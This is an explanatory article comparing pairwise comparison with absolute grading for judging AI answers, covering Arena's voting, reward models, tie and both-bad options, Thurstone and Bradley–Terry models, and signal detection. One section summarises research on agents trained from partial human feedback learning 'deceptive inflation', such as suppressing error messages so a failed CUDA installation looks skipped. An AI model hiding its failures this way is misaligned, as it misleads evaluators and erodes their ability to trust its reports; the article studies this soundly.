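# Pairwise comparison versus absolute grading when both answers contain flaws

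## Comparing, scoring and the problem of two flawed answers

There are two main ways to judge the answers of AI systems. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same question and decides which is better. In absolute grading, the rater gives a single answer a score or a pass/fail verdict on its own. The rater may be a paid annotator, a lawyer, a visitor to a public website or another language model. The judgments are used to rank AI models and to train new ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who tested both methods on legal work in *JudgmentBench*, observe that benchmark builders rarely justify their choice between them.

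When both answers contain flaws, a pairwise comparison still produces a winner, but the result does not show whether that answer was good or only less bad than the other. The winner may even be the worse answer, if most raters overlook the kind of error it contains. Psychologists, examiners, translation researchers and AI developers have all collected evidence on how often this happens and whether grading answers one at a time does any better.

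### What the judgments are for

One of the most cited rankings of AI models comes from Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to open in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side and votes before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count towards the ranking, and the site converts them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into one strength score per model. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that comparisons are more practical because it is hard to set a grading rubric that so many voters would apply alike, whereas any visitor can vote for the better of two answers. This argument concerns consistency and convenience and doesn't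 address which format makes a voter more likely to notice a mistake.

Training is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the best-known method, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, typically a second language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for any question and answer. Finally, they have the first model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

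In the standard set-up, a reward model learns its scores from comparisons, although the scores look like absolute grades. Each training pair has one answer marked as chosen and one as rejected, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be merely "less incorrect", and that a model can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong if the labels are good. That condition matters a great deal when errors are hard to see. Outcome reward models, which developers use for reasoning-heavy tasks such as mathematics, learn from absolute labels instead, with each answer marked correct or incorrect on its own.

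Ranking and training draw on some of the same votes. According to *How It Works*, Arena shares part of its visitors' feedback with model developers. When the site was called LMArena, it told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that compares or scores answers by following a written prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used one prompt of each kind. For comparisons, the judge received an instruction with two answers and had to output A, B, or C for a tie. The researchers ran each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. For absolute grading, the judge received one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. Such verdicts can replace human votes on a leaderboard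 or be used directly in training. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to write long research reports, using a model judge's verdicts to supply the reward. Lambert counts model judges as one type of reward model, and they closely resemble other reward models in that errors they miss go unpenalised.

### Six formats

In a forced choice, the rater must pick one answer and cannot declare a tie or reject both. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study compared drafts this way, and the comparison prompt in *Tournament-GRPO* includes the line "Select exactly 1 winner". Some early training projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other. This is also a forced choice, because a scale with an even number of points has no middle, but it records the strength of the preference too. Lambert notes that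 developers usually still reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

Some pairwise comparisons also let raters declare a tie, often as the midpoint of a five-point scale. A tie can mean that both answers are excellent, that both are useless, or that the rater could not decide. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the prevailing practice, borrowed from chess, of treating a draw as a sign that the two models are similarly strong and adjusting both ratings accordingly.

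The same ambiguity came up on the discussion page of Judge Arena, a site for comparing model judges that offered only A, B or tie. ChuckMcSneed, in *Add "both bad" option*, asked for a fourth button. Another user agreed, having often seen both judges give 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserved a 2. A member of Atla, the organisation behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already covered every case, and that adding "both bad" could lead to "both good", "both mediocre" and so on. The user objected that when every model fails a hard task, the results show only ties. Atla's three options cover every possible ranking of two answers, but they don't record how good the answers are.

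Adding a both-bad option to a comparison restores some of that information. Arena's voters have long been able to choose the first answer, the second answer, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the last option with a small model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*(A) and *q*(B), and has an acceptability threshold *r*, the lowest quality they will accept. If max(*q*(A), *q*(B)) < *r*, the voter chooses "both are bad"; otherwise, they vote for whichever answer seems better. In this model, a both-bad vote is an absolute judgment made within a comparison. Real voters may not follow this rule so neatly. Chiang and colleagues introduced "tie" and "both are bad" together as options for people who are unsure, and some votes may express only that uncertainty.

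The simplest form of absolute grading is a single overall score. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under many chatbots' answers are a two-point scale. A score indicates how good an answer is only if raters agree on what each level means. According to Tripathi and colleagues, raters commonly differ both in what they count as a good answer and in how they map quality onto the scale.

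A rubric is a written list of criteria that the rater scores separately before adding up the scores. The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* award points for elements of structure, style and substance and subtract points for fabricated or irrelevant material. A common variant multiplies each criterion's score by a weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. Others can audit a rubric score because each point has a stated reason. However, as Yang and colleagues warn, a rubric limits the rater's attention to what its author anticipated, and a rater's overall impression of an answer can influence the marks on individual criteria.

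In error marking, the rater highlights each error in a text and labels its type and severity. Translation researchers have used this method the most. Process reward models in AI are trained on similar labels, which mark each step in a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect but don't indicate severity.

### One pair of flawed answers

Suppose a user asks for a short program, in the language Python, that averages a list of numbers. Answer A reads:

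```python
def average(numbers)
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The first line lacks the colon that Python requires at its end. The program will not start, the error message points to the faulty line, and typing one character repairs it. Answer B reads:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        total += numbers[i]
        count += 1
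    return total / count
```

Answer B runs, but the "- 1" in the fourth line ends the loop one step early, so the program leaves out the last number without any warning. For 2, 4 and 9, it returns 3 instead of the correct average of 5. For 10, 10 and 10, it returns 10, so a rater who happens to try that list will think the program is correct.

In the time they have, most raters notice the missing colon (a visible error) but miss the dropped number (a hidden error). An error's detection probability is the chance that a rater notices it. Answer B's error is also more harmful, since a user could rely on wrong averages for months, so A ought to rank above B. Someone who cares only whether code runs could defend the opposite order, which is one reason raters need to know which criterion they are applying. Whichever order is used, neither program as delivered does what the user asked.

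| Format | Rater misses the dropped number | Rater notices both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B wins | A wins |
| Comparison with ties | B wins | A wins, or a tie if the rater regards both as failures |
| Comparison with a both-bad option | B wins | Both bad, or A wins if the rater forgives a missing colon |
| Single overall score | Low for A, high for B | Low for both, lower for B if the rater weighs the consequences |
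| Rubric | A loses points for not running; B loses none | B also loses points, if some criterion covers wrong results |
| Error marking | One minor error in A, none in B | One minor error in A, one major error in B |

When the rater misses the dropped number, B comes out ahead in every row. Raters cannot penalise an error they have not noticed, whether they compare answers, give single scores or have a both-bad button. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, closer scrutiny lowers the perceived quality of an unchanged answer. Without that scrutiny, *q*(B) stays above the threshold, and the voter does not reject a pair if either answer is above it.

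Any advantage of one format over another must therefore come from elsewhere. A format may change the chance that the rater notices B's error. A rubric with the line "uses every number in the list" would probably raise it, because the rater has to check. A format may also change how heavily the rater counts the dropped number against the missing colon. Finally, formats differ in how much of the rater's judgment they record. A forced choice records only that A won, as it would if A were flawless and B were poor, while error marking records both faults and their severity.

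### Three questions and two hypotheses

Studies of these formats measure different things, so a result about one does not necessarily settle another. Some measure which format ranks answers better, which for this pair means placing A above B. Others measure which format helps raters find more errors, such as the dropped number here. A few examine which format can establish that neither answer is good enough.

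Success on one count does not guarantee success on the others. A rater could place A first because its code is shorter and never see what is wrong with B. A careful grader could find both errors and give both programs the lowest mark, which provides no ranking. A panel making forced choices could order a hundred answers perfectly, yet its votes would not show whether all hundred were unusable. The main test in *JudgmentBench*, for example, measures ranking. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and checked how well each format recovered that order. A format could do well on that test even if raters using it missed particular mistakes.

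The hypothesis is that comparisons favor the answer whose error is harder to see. A rater choosing between two answers needs only one deciding difference, and can spot the missing colon within seconds. After that, the rater has little reason to trace B's loop. A rater who grades B alone has to look for faults in B itself. In a related argument, Tripathi and colleagues argue that placing answers side by side amplifies subtle and often unimportant differences in tone or style. They use the term "distractor feature" for a property that is irrelevant to the criterion being judged, such as a confident manner. If B came with a confident explanation of how it works, the explanation would be a distractor feature, and on this hypothesis it would help B more in a comparison than in a separate grading.

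The rival hypothesis is that seeing two answers together exposes errors. Answer A adds up the whole list and answer B stops one number short, so a rater who reads them side by side has a reason to ask why they differ, and the difference is where the hidden error is. A rater who sees only B gets no such hint. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, offers some support, since its model judges graded answers more accurately when they saw two at once. The study was about language quality, so it bears only indirectly on faulty code. Comparison also would not reveal the error if both programs dropped the last number.

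Both hypotheses could be true, because one is about choosing between two answers and the other is about seeing both. *MENLO* shows that these can be separated, since its judges saw both answers but graded each one individually and could give both the same grade. Most experiments compare choosing between two answers with scoring one answer alone. This changes both what the rater sees and what the rater must decide, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

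## What comparisons and scores record

The theory of pairwise comparison comes from psychologists who wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. People who compare the same two samples on different days do not always choose the same one. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency to work out how far apart the samples are in quality.

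In this model, a person who looks at a specimen perceives some degree of excellence, which fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value. The standard deviation of these perceptions is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion", and an ambiguous specimen has a large one. The person chooses whichever specimen seems better at that moment. When two specimens are close in quality, the fluctuations often reverse their order; when they are far apart, this rarely happens. The share of choices that each specimen wins therefore gives the distance between them:

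S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. x₁₂ is the share of choices won by the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. ρ is the correlation between the two perceptions in a single judgment. It is positive if a generous mood makes both specimens look better, and negative if one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected these effects to be small for complex material such as handwriting and usually set ρ to zero. The simplest version, Case V, also assumes equal dispersions. In that case, if people choose the first specimen 84% of the time, x₁₂ is 1 and the two specimens lie 1.41 dispersions apart.

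Thurstone's law originally described one person judging each pair many times. He had to assume that perceptions across a group also follow a normal curve to apply it to a group whose members judge each pair once. He thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. Hidden errors create such a split because a few raters notice a serious fault that the others miss.

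### Distances without a zero

The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its ratings, replaces the normal curve with a logistic curve that is easier to calculate. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929, and Bradley and Terry popularised it in the 1950s. The two curves give nearly identical estimates, as *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes. If answers A and B have qualities *q*(A) and *q*(B), then:

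P(A beats B) = exp(*q*(A)) / (exp(*q*(A)) + exp(*q*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q*(A) − *q*(B))))

The last expression depends only on the difference between the qualities. A wins 73% of comparisons whether the qualities are 2 and 1 or −8 and −9. Adding any constant to both qualities leaves every prediction unchanged, so the right pair of values can't be determined from any number of votes. Statisticians therefore choose a zero point themselves. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires all the qualities to add up to zero. Bradley and Terry originally wrote the model with positive strengths instead of qualities. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) points out that multiplying every strength in that version by the same number also leaves the predictions unchanged.

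A rating of zero on such a scale means "average for this set of answers", which could be superb or useless. Questionnaires in psychology have the same problem. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) warns that preferring one item to another does not show whether either is attractive, and proposes three methods that may recover an absolute zero point. When raters only compare answers to the same question, the unknown constant can also differ between questions. The best answer to one question may then be worse than the worst answer to another, and the votes will not show it.

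### Ties and rejections

A forced choice doesn't record how good either answer is. It also hides near-equality, because a rater who sees no difference must still pick a winner. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge's perception is not sharp enough to detect very small differences. It adds a perception threshold α, which a difference in quality has to overcome. Writing *d* for *q*(A) − *q*(B):

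P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − α)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(*d* + α))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle, that allowing ties should not disturb the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With strengths *a* = exp(*q*(A)) and *b* = exp(*q*(B)), and a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

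P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*))

P(tie) = 2ν√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*))

Suppose that equally good answers tie half the time, which corresponds to α = 1.10 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. If A has quality 2 and B has quality 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that A wins 48% of the time and ties 42%, while Davidson's predicts 39% and 47%. Each model gives the same figures for qualities of −8 and −9. A tie becomes more likely as the gap between two answers shrinks, whether both are excellent or both are worthless, so a tie cannot be used to record that both answers were rejected.

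Chen, Yang and colleagues used these models to build training methods in which a tie pushes the estimated difference between two answers towards zero. A tie between two wrong answers therefore doesn't teach the model to avoid either one. Many analysts simply count a tie as half a win for each side. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) did this in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, and in one simulation their rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with the average scores even when half of the outcomes were ties. Ties need not distort a ranking, but they add no information about whether the answers are acceptable.

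A voter rejects both answers when neither reaches the acceptability threshold *r*. If *r* is 0, the voter accepts at least one answer when the qualities are 2 and 1, and rejects both when they are −8 and −9. The threshold therefore distinguishes two pairs that are identical under the Bradley–Terry model. Some reward models can make the same distinction because they include an option to reject every answer.

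The threshold supplies a zero point, but it varies from voter to voter. Adding 10 to both qualities and to *r* would again change nothing, so a both-bad vote shows only where the answers stand relative to what that voter will accept. Chen and colleagues list three reasons why voters might reject the same two models more often. Voters might raise their thresholds, they might look more closely and notice more flaws, or the answers themselves might get worse, for example because the questions become harder.

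### A worked illustration

The discussion so far concerns quality as raters perceive it. The two faulty programs can also show how hidden errors affect each format. A lacks a colon and will not start, while B leaves out the last number without raising an error. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose A contains an error of severity 1 that raters notice 90% of the time, and B contains an error of severity 5 that they notice 20% of the time. Noticing one error does not affect the chance of noticing the other. Raters deduct the severity of each error they notice, choose the answer with the smaller deduction, and toss a coin if they notice nothing. The table shows the results for these raters and for a second group who notice B's error 70% of the time.

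| What the rater notices | Choice | Share of raters if 20% notice B's error | Share of raters if 70% notice B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's error | B | 72% | 27% |
| Both errors | A | 18% | 63% |
| Only B's error | A | 2% | 7% |
| Neither error | Coin toss | 8% | 3% |
| **Comparisons won by B** | | **76%** | **28.5%** |

With the less observant raters, B, the worse program, wins 76% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would place B 1.15 units above A, and collecting more votes would only make that estimate more precise. Raising the severity of B's error from 5 to 500 would leave B's share at 76%, because the few raters who notice the error already vote for A, and each vote counts the same however severe the error is.

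Averaged scores do reflect severity. The mean deduction is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for B, so the averages correctly rank A first. But the gap is only 0.1, and B's scores vary widely because most raters deduct nothing and a few deduct 5. The variance of a single deduction is 0.09 for A and 4 for B. Each program needs about 1,600 ratings for the gap to reach two standard errors. With only five or ten ratings per program, a developer would usually see B ahead or get no reliable result.

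Pass/fail grades lose this small advantage. If raters fail any program in which they notice an error, 90% of them fail A and only 20% fail B. Even among the more observant raters, 70% fail B, so A still fails more often. If the pass mark instead allows an error of severity 1, everyone passes A, and B does worse. Absolute grading can record differences in severity only to the extent that its scale has separate grades for them, and a strict pass mark treats a missing colon and a wrong result as the same failure.

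With a both-bad option and the same strict standard, the 18% of raters who notice both errors would reject both programs. Those raters supplied most of A's votes. Among the votes that still name a winner, B gets 76 for every 6 that go to A, a share of 93%. The option records valuable information about acceptability, but a ranking that counts only decisive votes gets worse because it loses the votes of the raters who noticed both errors. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that a threshold changes which comparisons end in a decision. The stronger model's share stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out favour it as often as those that remain.

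The split among raters also means that the normal curve assumed in Thurstone's law fits poorly. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the law in a form that predicts win rates from each item's average perceived quality and dispersion. With the averages and dispersions in this illustration, the law predicts that B wins 48% of comparisons, but B actually wins 76%. A minority of raters who see something serious can pull down an item's average even when comparthe comparisons follow what most raters see.

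Comparisons become more accurate as more raters notice B's error. When 70% notice it, B wins only 28.5% of the time. The gap between the mean deductions grows from 0.1 to 2.6, and by the same calculation about four ratings of each program are enough to separate them. Comparisons rank the programs correctly once more than 47% of raters notice B's error, and averaged scores do so once more than 18% notice it. The two formats therefore produce different orders only when the share is between 18% and 47%. Below 18%, B ranks first even with unlimited ratings.

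As a hidden error becomes more severe, the gap widens between the share of raters who must notice it under average scoring and the share who must notice it under pairwise comparison. At a severity of 50, averaging requires only 1.8% of raters to notice the error, while comparison still requires 47%. Scoring works best when a fault is rare but catastrophic, a few raters can see it, and the scale is long enough for them to express how bad it is. For more ordinary faults, getting raters to notice the error helps more than changing how they report it.

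The illustration assumes that raters either notice a fault fully or miss it, and that they are equally likely to notice it in every format. It also doesn't separate a rater's ability to perceive a fault from their readiness to report one, as signal detection theory does. If seeing two programs together raised the chance of noticing the dropped number from 0.2 to 0.5, comparisons would rank the pair correctly. The argument for scoring therefore depends on how much seeing the programs together helps raters notice faults, which has to be measured by experiment.

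### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful raters could find the dropped number by reading the program. Other errors are not visible in what the rater receives. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands or consult web pages that the user never opens, and the user then judges a short report of the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a system learns when people compare its work on such partial evidence.

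In one model of human feedback, an agent passes through a sequence of states with a true value G. The evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares two sequences by the expected value of each under that belief, called G_obs. If evaluators saw everything, G could be recovered from their comparisons up to an added constant, which wouldn't matter because adding the same amount to every sequence doesn't change which behaviour is best. If they see only part, and the same events always produce the same observations, standard training learns G_obs instead.

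Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the evaluator can be wrong:

- Overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is.
- Underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs), the amount by which it looks worse.

On average, the less observant raters in the illustration overestimate A by 0.1 and B by 4. An agent can learn to produce such errors during training. Its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, shows *deceptive inflation* when it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than some reference policy. It shows *overjustification* when it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true value, meaning that it gives up true value to make its work look as good as it is. By the main theorem, if training selects a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the selected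 policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one.

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The evaluator sees a log of the output. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If a normal installation fails, the log shows an error. If an installation with suppressed messages fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure and 1 − *p* to the agent having skipped the step.

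When *p* is low, a concealed failure looks better than a visible one, and a successful installation looks equally good with or without the suppression. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. The researchers calculated the value of *p* at which the agent should switch to installing CUDA openly, and in simulations with an artificial evaluator it switched at exactly that value. Suspicion protects the evaluator here, but too much of it may lead the agent to fill the log with detail the evaluator doesn't want, because the agent expects silence to count against it.

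The evaluators in this model make comparisons, but having them score each log separately would not solve the problem. They would report each log's apparent value, G_obs, so a hidden failure would still outscore a visible one. A correct account of what evaluators believe when they see a silent log could help. Lang and colleagues built such an account into the training and reached the best policy in three of four test cases in which the standard method had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with several different sets of values, so even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs was not enough to identify the right set. Nobody has that knowledge outside a simulation, so showing the evaluator more of the work is the more practical remedy.

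### Rare but serious errors

A ranking can fail to reflect how severe errors are, even when every error is detected. Levtsov and Ustalov showed this with automatic metrics, which detect all errors. They ranked the same systems once by global scores, which measure a system's performance over a whole test set, and once with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the system whose output was closer to the correct answer won each comparison.

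One experiment used six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. The researchers added long random strings to 5% of outputs. Two global scores, which count the edits needed to reach the correct text, dropped sharply for the damaged versions and ranked them near the bottom. The pairwise rankings stayed largely stable because a ruined output can lose each comparison only once. A system that would otherwise win 70% of its comparisons still wins 66.5% if it fails completely on one question in twenty.

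Their results also show that absolute scores can be insensitive to severe errors. A third global score, chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, was about as stable as the comparisons. The number of edits keeps rising as the random string gets longer, whereas an overlap score cannot fall below zero. Similarly, someone using a five-point scale cannot give a dangerous answer less than the lowest mark, even if they have already given that mark to merely poor answers.

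In another test, nine systems classified online comments as toxic or harmless by giving each comment a number between 0 and 1. In each comparison, the system closer to the correct label won. XGBoost was the least accurate of the nine, at 75%, but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking because it answered only 0 or 1. Its correct answers narrowly beat those of every system that had hedged with a number like 0.97. Its wrong answers were as far from the correct label as possible, but each of those losses counted no more than a narrow one.

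Levtsov and Ustalov present comparisons' tolerance of rare but significant errors partly as a strength. They argue that global scores underestimate strong systems that make such errors, and that comparisons help to identify these systems. That may suit someone looking for a promising system to improve, but it is much less suitable for a hospital or a bank, where one disastrous answer in twenty may rule a system out however good the other nineteen are. They recommend filtering out extreme cases or using several metrics. Their study covered only three datasets, and its text-writing systems were older models such as Llama 2, but a disastrous answer counts as only one loss per comparison whichever models are involved.

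*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives some evidence that recording the size of a preference helps in training. Models trained with this information received better ratings and scored higher on preference benchmarks. Both measure what people or their substitutes prefer, so they don't show whether the models also made fewer hidden errors.

### Raters who use scales differently

The usual reason for collecting comparisons, even though they can't record severity as scores can, is that people use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores all lie between 0 and 0.4. If each reviews one of two papers, the lenient reviewer's paper always scores higher, whichever is better. Subtracting each reviewer's average would correct simple leniency, but real differences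 are often more complicated, and a reviewer who has graded only one item has no useful average to subtract. A comparison avoids the problem because the same person judges both items.

Wang and Shah proved that raters' scores contain usable information beyond the order in which each rater ranks the papers, although many researchers had concluded for this reason that they do not. For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer is randomly assigned one of the papers. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 0.7 and the better one scores 0.3. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore no better than guessing, but the gap between the scores is 0.8 when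 that choice is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

Their method uses this by picking the paper with the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores. With one of their suggested formulas, it picks the better paper 54% of the time in this example. They proved that a method of this kind beats guessing for any two reviewers, however strangely they use the scale, as long as each gives better papers higher scores. The gain is small, and the proof doesn't cover hidden errors, because a reviewer who misses a serious fault may well give the worse paper the higher score.

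Comparisons may also be easier to make. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as a person's age or the area of a circle, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into an order and checked which group had ordered the pairs more accurately. The comparisons were wrong 17% of the time for distances between cities and 6% for areas of circles, while the orderings derived from numbers were wrong 46% and 18% of the time. Comparisons had the lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks.

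In one task, Shah and colleagues had participants either count the misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs or choose which of two paragraphs had more. Comparisons were wrong 40% of the time, and orderings based on the counts were wrong 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The median time was 525 seconds for counting and 144 for comparing, but the extra time did not make the ordering more accurate. They scored equal counts as half an error, which may have raised the error rate for counting, since small whole numbers often coincide. Even so, neither format did well when people had to search for the misspellings.

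A single score can contain more information than a single comparison, which yields at most one yes-or-no answer. However, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that this does not give scores an advantage that grows with more data. As the number of judgments rises, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both formats, apart from constant factors. The better format is therefore the one with sufficiently less noise per judgment. Developers can estimate this noise by first testing both formats on a few items whose true quality they know.

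Coarse scales, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, are a poor way to rank answers of similar quality. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyses a model in which all raters agree on the order of the items, but each approves only the items above a private threshold. A rater's verdicts can separate two items only if that rater's threshold falls between them. The number of raters needed to put nearly all of *n* items in the right order grows with *n*², whereas the number of well-chosen comparisons needed to order them completely grows with *n* log *n*. For 100 items, *n*² is 10,000 and *n* log₂ *n* is about 660, though these figures illustrate rates of growth rather than exact requirements.

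Mathematical results on scores and comparisons differ on which format is better, but they all assume that raters make no mistakes or that their mistakes average out. The mistakes caused by a hidden error do not average out, because most raters make the same one. Approval votes depend on thresholds, which make them very inefficient for ranking but give them the one clear advantage of showing when both answers fall below every rater's standard. No number of comparisons between the two answers could establish that.

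## Laboratory experiments on detection and choice

Only experiments can show whether people notice more when they see two things together. The oldest relevant experiments come from research on vision and hearing. In a yes/no task, an observer looks at one display and reports whether it contained a faint pattern. In two-alternative forced choice, the observer sees two displays, usually one after the other, and reports which contained the pattern.

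Psychologists analyse both tasks with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street trying to tell whether a person is approaching. The theory assumes that the brain combines the sound of footsteps, a vague outline and any other clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies between occasions, following a normal distribution, and its average is higher when someone is there. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). In a yes/no task, the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Two observers with the same d′ can have different criteria, so one may answer "yes" more readily than the other.

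### Why forced choice does better at detection

Suppose that d′ is 1. The evidence then averages 0 without a pattern and 1 with it, and has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An unbiased yes/no observer puts the criterion halfway between, at 0.5. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*:

P(correct, yes/no) = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5) = 69%

This holds whether or not the pattern is there, because the criterion is equally far from both averages. In forced choice, the observer picks the display with the stronger evidence, and is right whenever the evidence from the display with the pattern exceeds the evidence from the other. The difference between them averages 1. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its standard deviation is √2:

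P(correct, forced choice) = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

The extra seven points in the second task come from having two pieces of evidence and knowing that exactly one display contains the pattern, not from sharper eyesight. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, tested the same people on forced choice and on three versions of the yes/no task. The contrast that people needed to reach a d′ of 1 differed between tasks by less than about 12% on average. This suggests that, for simple patterns, a second display does little or nothing to make the first one easier to perceive.

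Forced choice also has the advantage of needing no criterion. A yes/no observer with a d′ of 1 and a strict criterion of 1.5 reports only 31% of the patterns and is right 62% of the time overall. The problem gets worse when flaws are rare. Suppose one answer in ten contains a flaw and a grader wants to be right as often as possible. By Landy's formula, the best criterion is then 2.7, where the grader catches fewer than 5% of the flaws. If missing a flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0.5. Landy notes that people are bad at finding the right criterion when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Graders who expect most answers to be sound may therefore pass errors that they half noticed.

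Forced choice produces noisy results, because an observer who sees nothing still picks the right display half the time. *Are you sure?*, a study of visual testing, reports that forced choice needs roughly twice as many trials for a stable result.

### Two flawed answers break the assumption

In a typical forced-choice experiment in *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision* (Foley and Legge, 1981), the signal appeared in "one and only one" of the two intervals. Nobody can guarantee that exactly one of two AI answers is flawed. If both are, a rater who has to point to the flawed one will be right even without reading either answer.

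A rater forced to choose the better answer will pick the one with less evidence of a flaw. If a visible error has a d′ of 3 and a hidden error has a d′ of 1, the answer with the hidden error wins Φ(2/√2) = 92% of comparisons. A yes/no grader with a criterion of 0.5 would flag the visible error 99% of the time and the hidden one 69% of the time, and would therefore reject both answers in 69% of cases. The same grader would wrongly flag 31% of sound answers. If both errors have a d′ of 1, each answer wins half of the comparisons, while the yes/no grader rejects both 48% of the time.

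These figures, like the invented ones for the two faulty programs, assume that judges perceive equally well in every format. They show that the textbook advantage of forced choice applies when one item is known to be clean. When neither is clean, only judging each answer separately, the format that looks less sensitive, can reveal that both are bad.

### What radiologists see side by side

Radiology has used both formats on realistic material. In many studies, readers rate their confidence that an image shows disease. Researchers then plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of diseased images that readers flag against the share of healthy images that they flag by mistake, at every cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Under the assumptions above,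 this area is also the accuracy of forced choice, so a reader with a d′ of 1 would have an area of 0.76. Single ratings can therefore give the same information about sensitivity as comparisons if the scale is fine enough and the reader uses it consistently. Burgess (1995), in *Comparison of receiver operating characteristic and forced choice observer performance measurement methods*, complained that the ROC method had been so successful that many people saw it as an end in itself.

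Rating scales can miss small differences. *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) compared medical images before and after digital compression, which discards some detail. When observers had to choose the better of two images, they picked the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time (a d′ of about 0.6). A rating scale with a few fixed steps was significantly worse at detecting the difference. The researchers concluded that observers are highly sensitive to small differences in presentation when they review images side by side.

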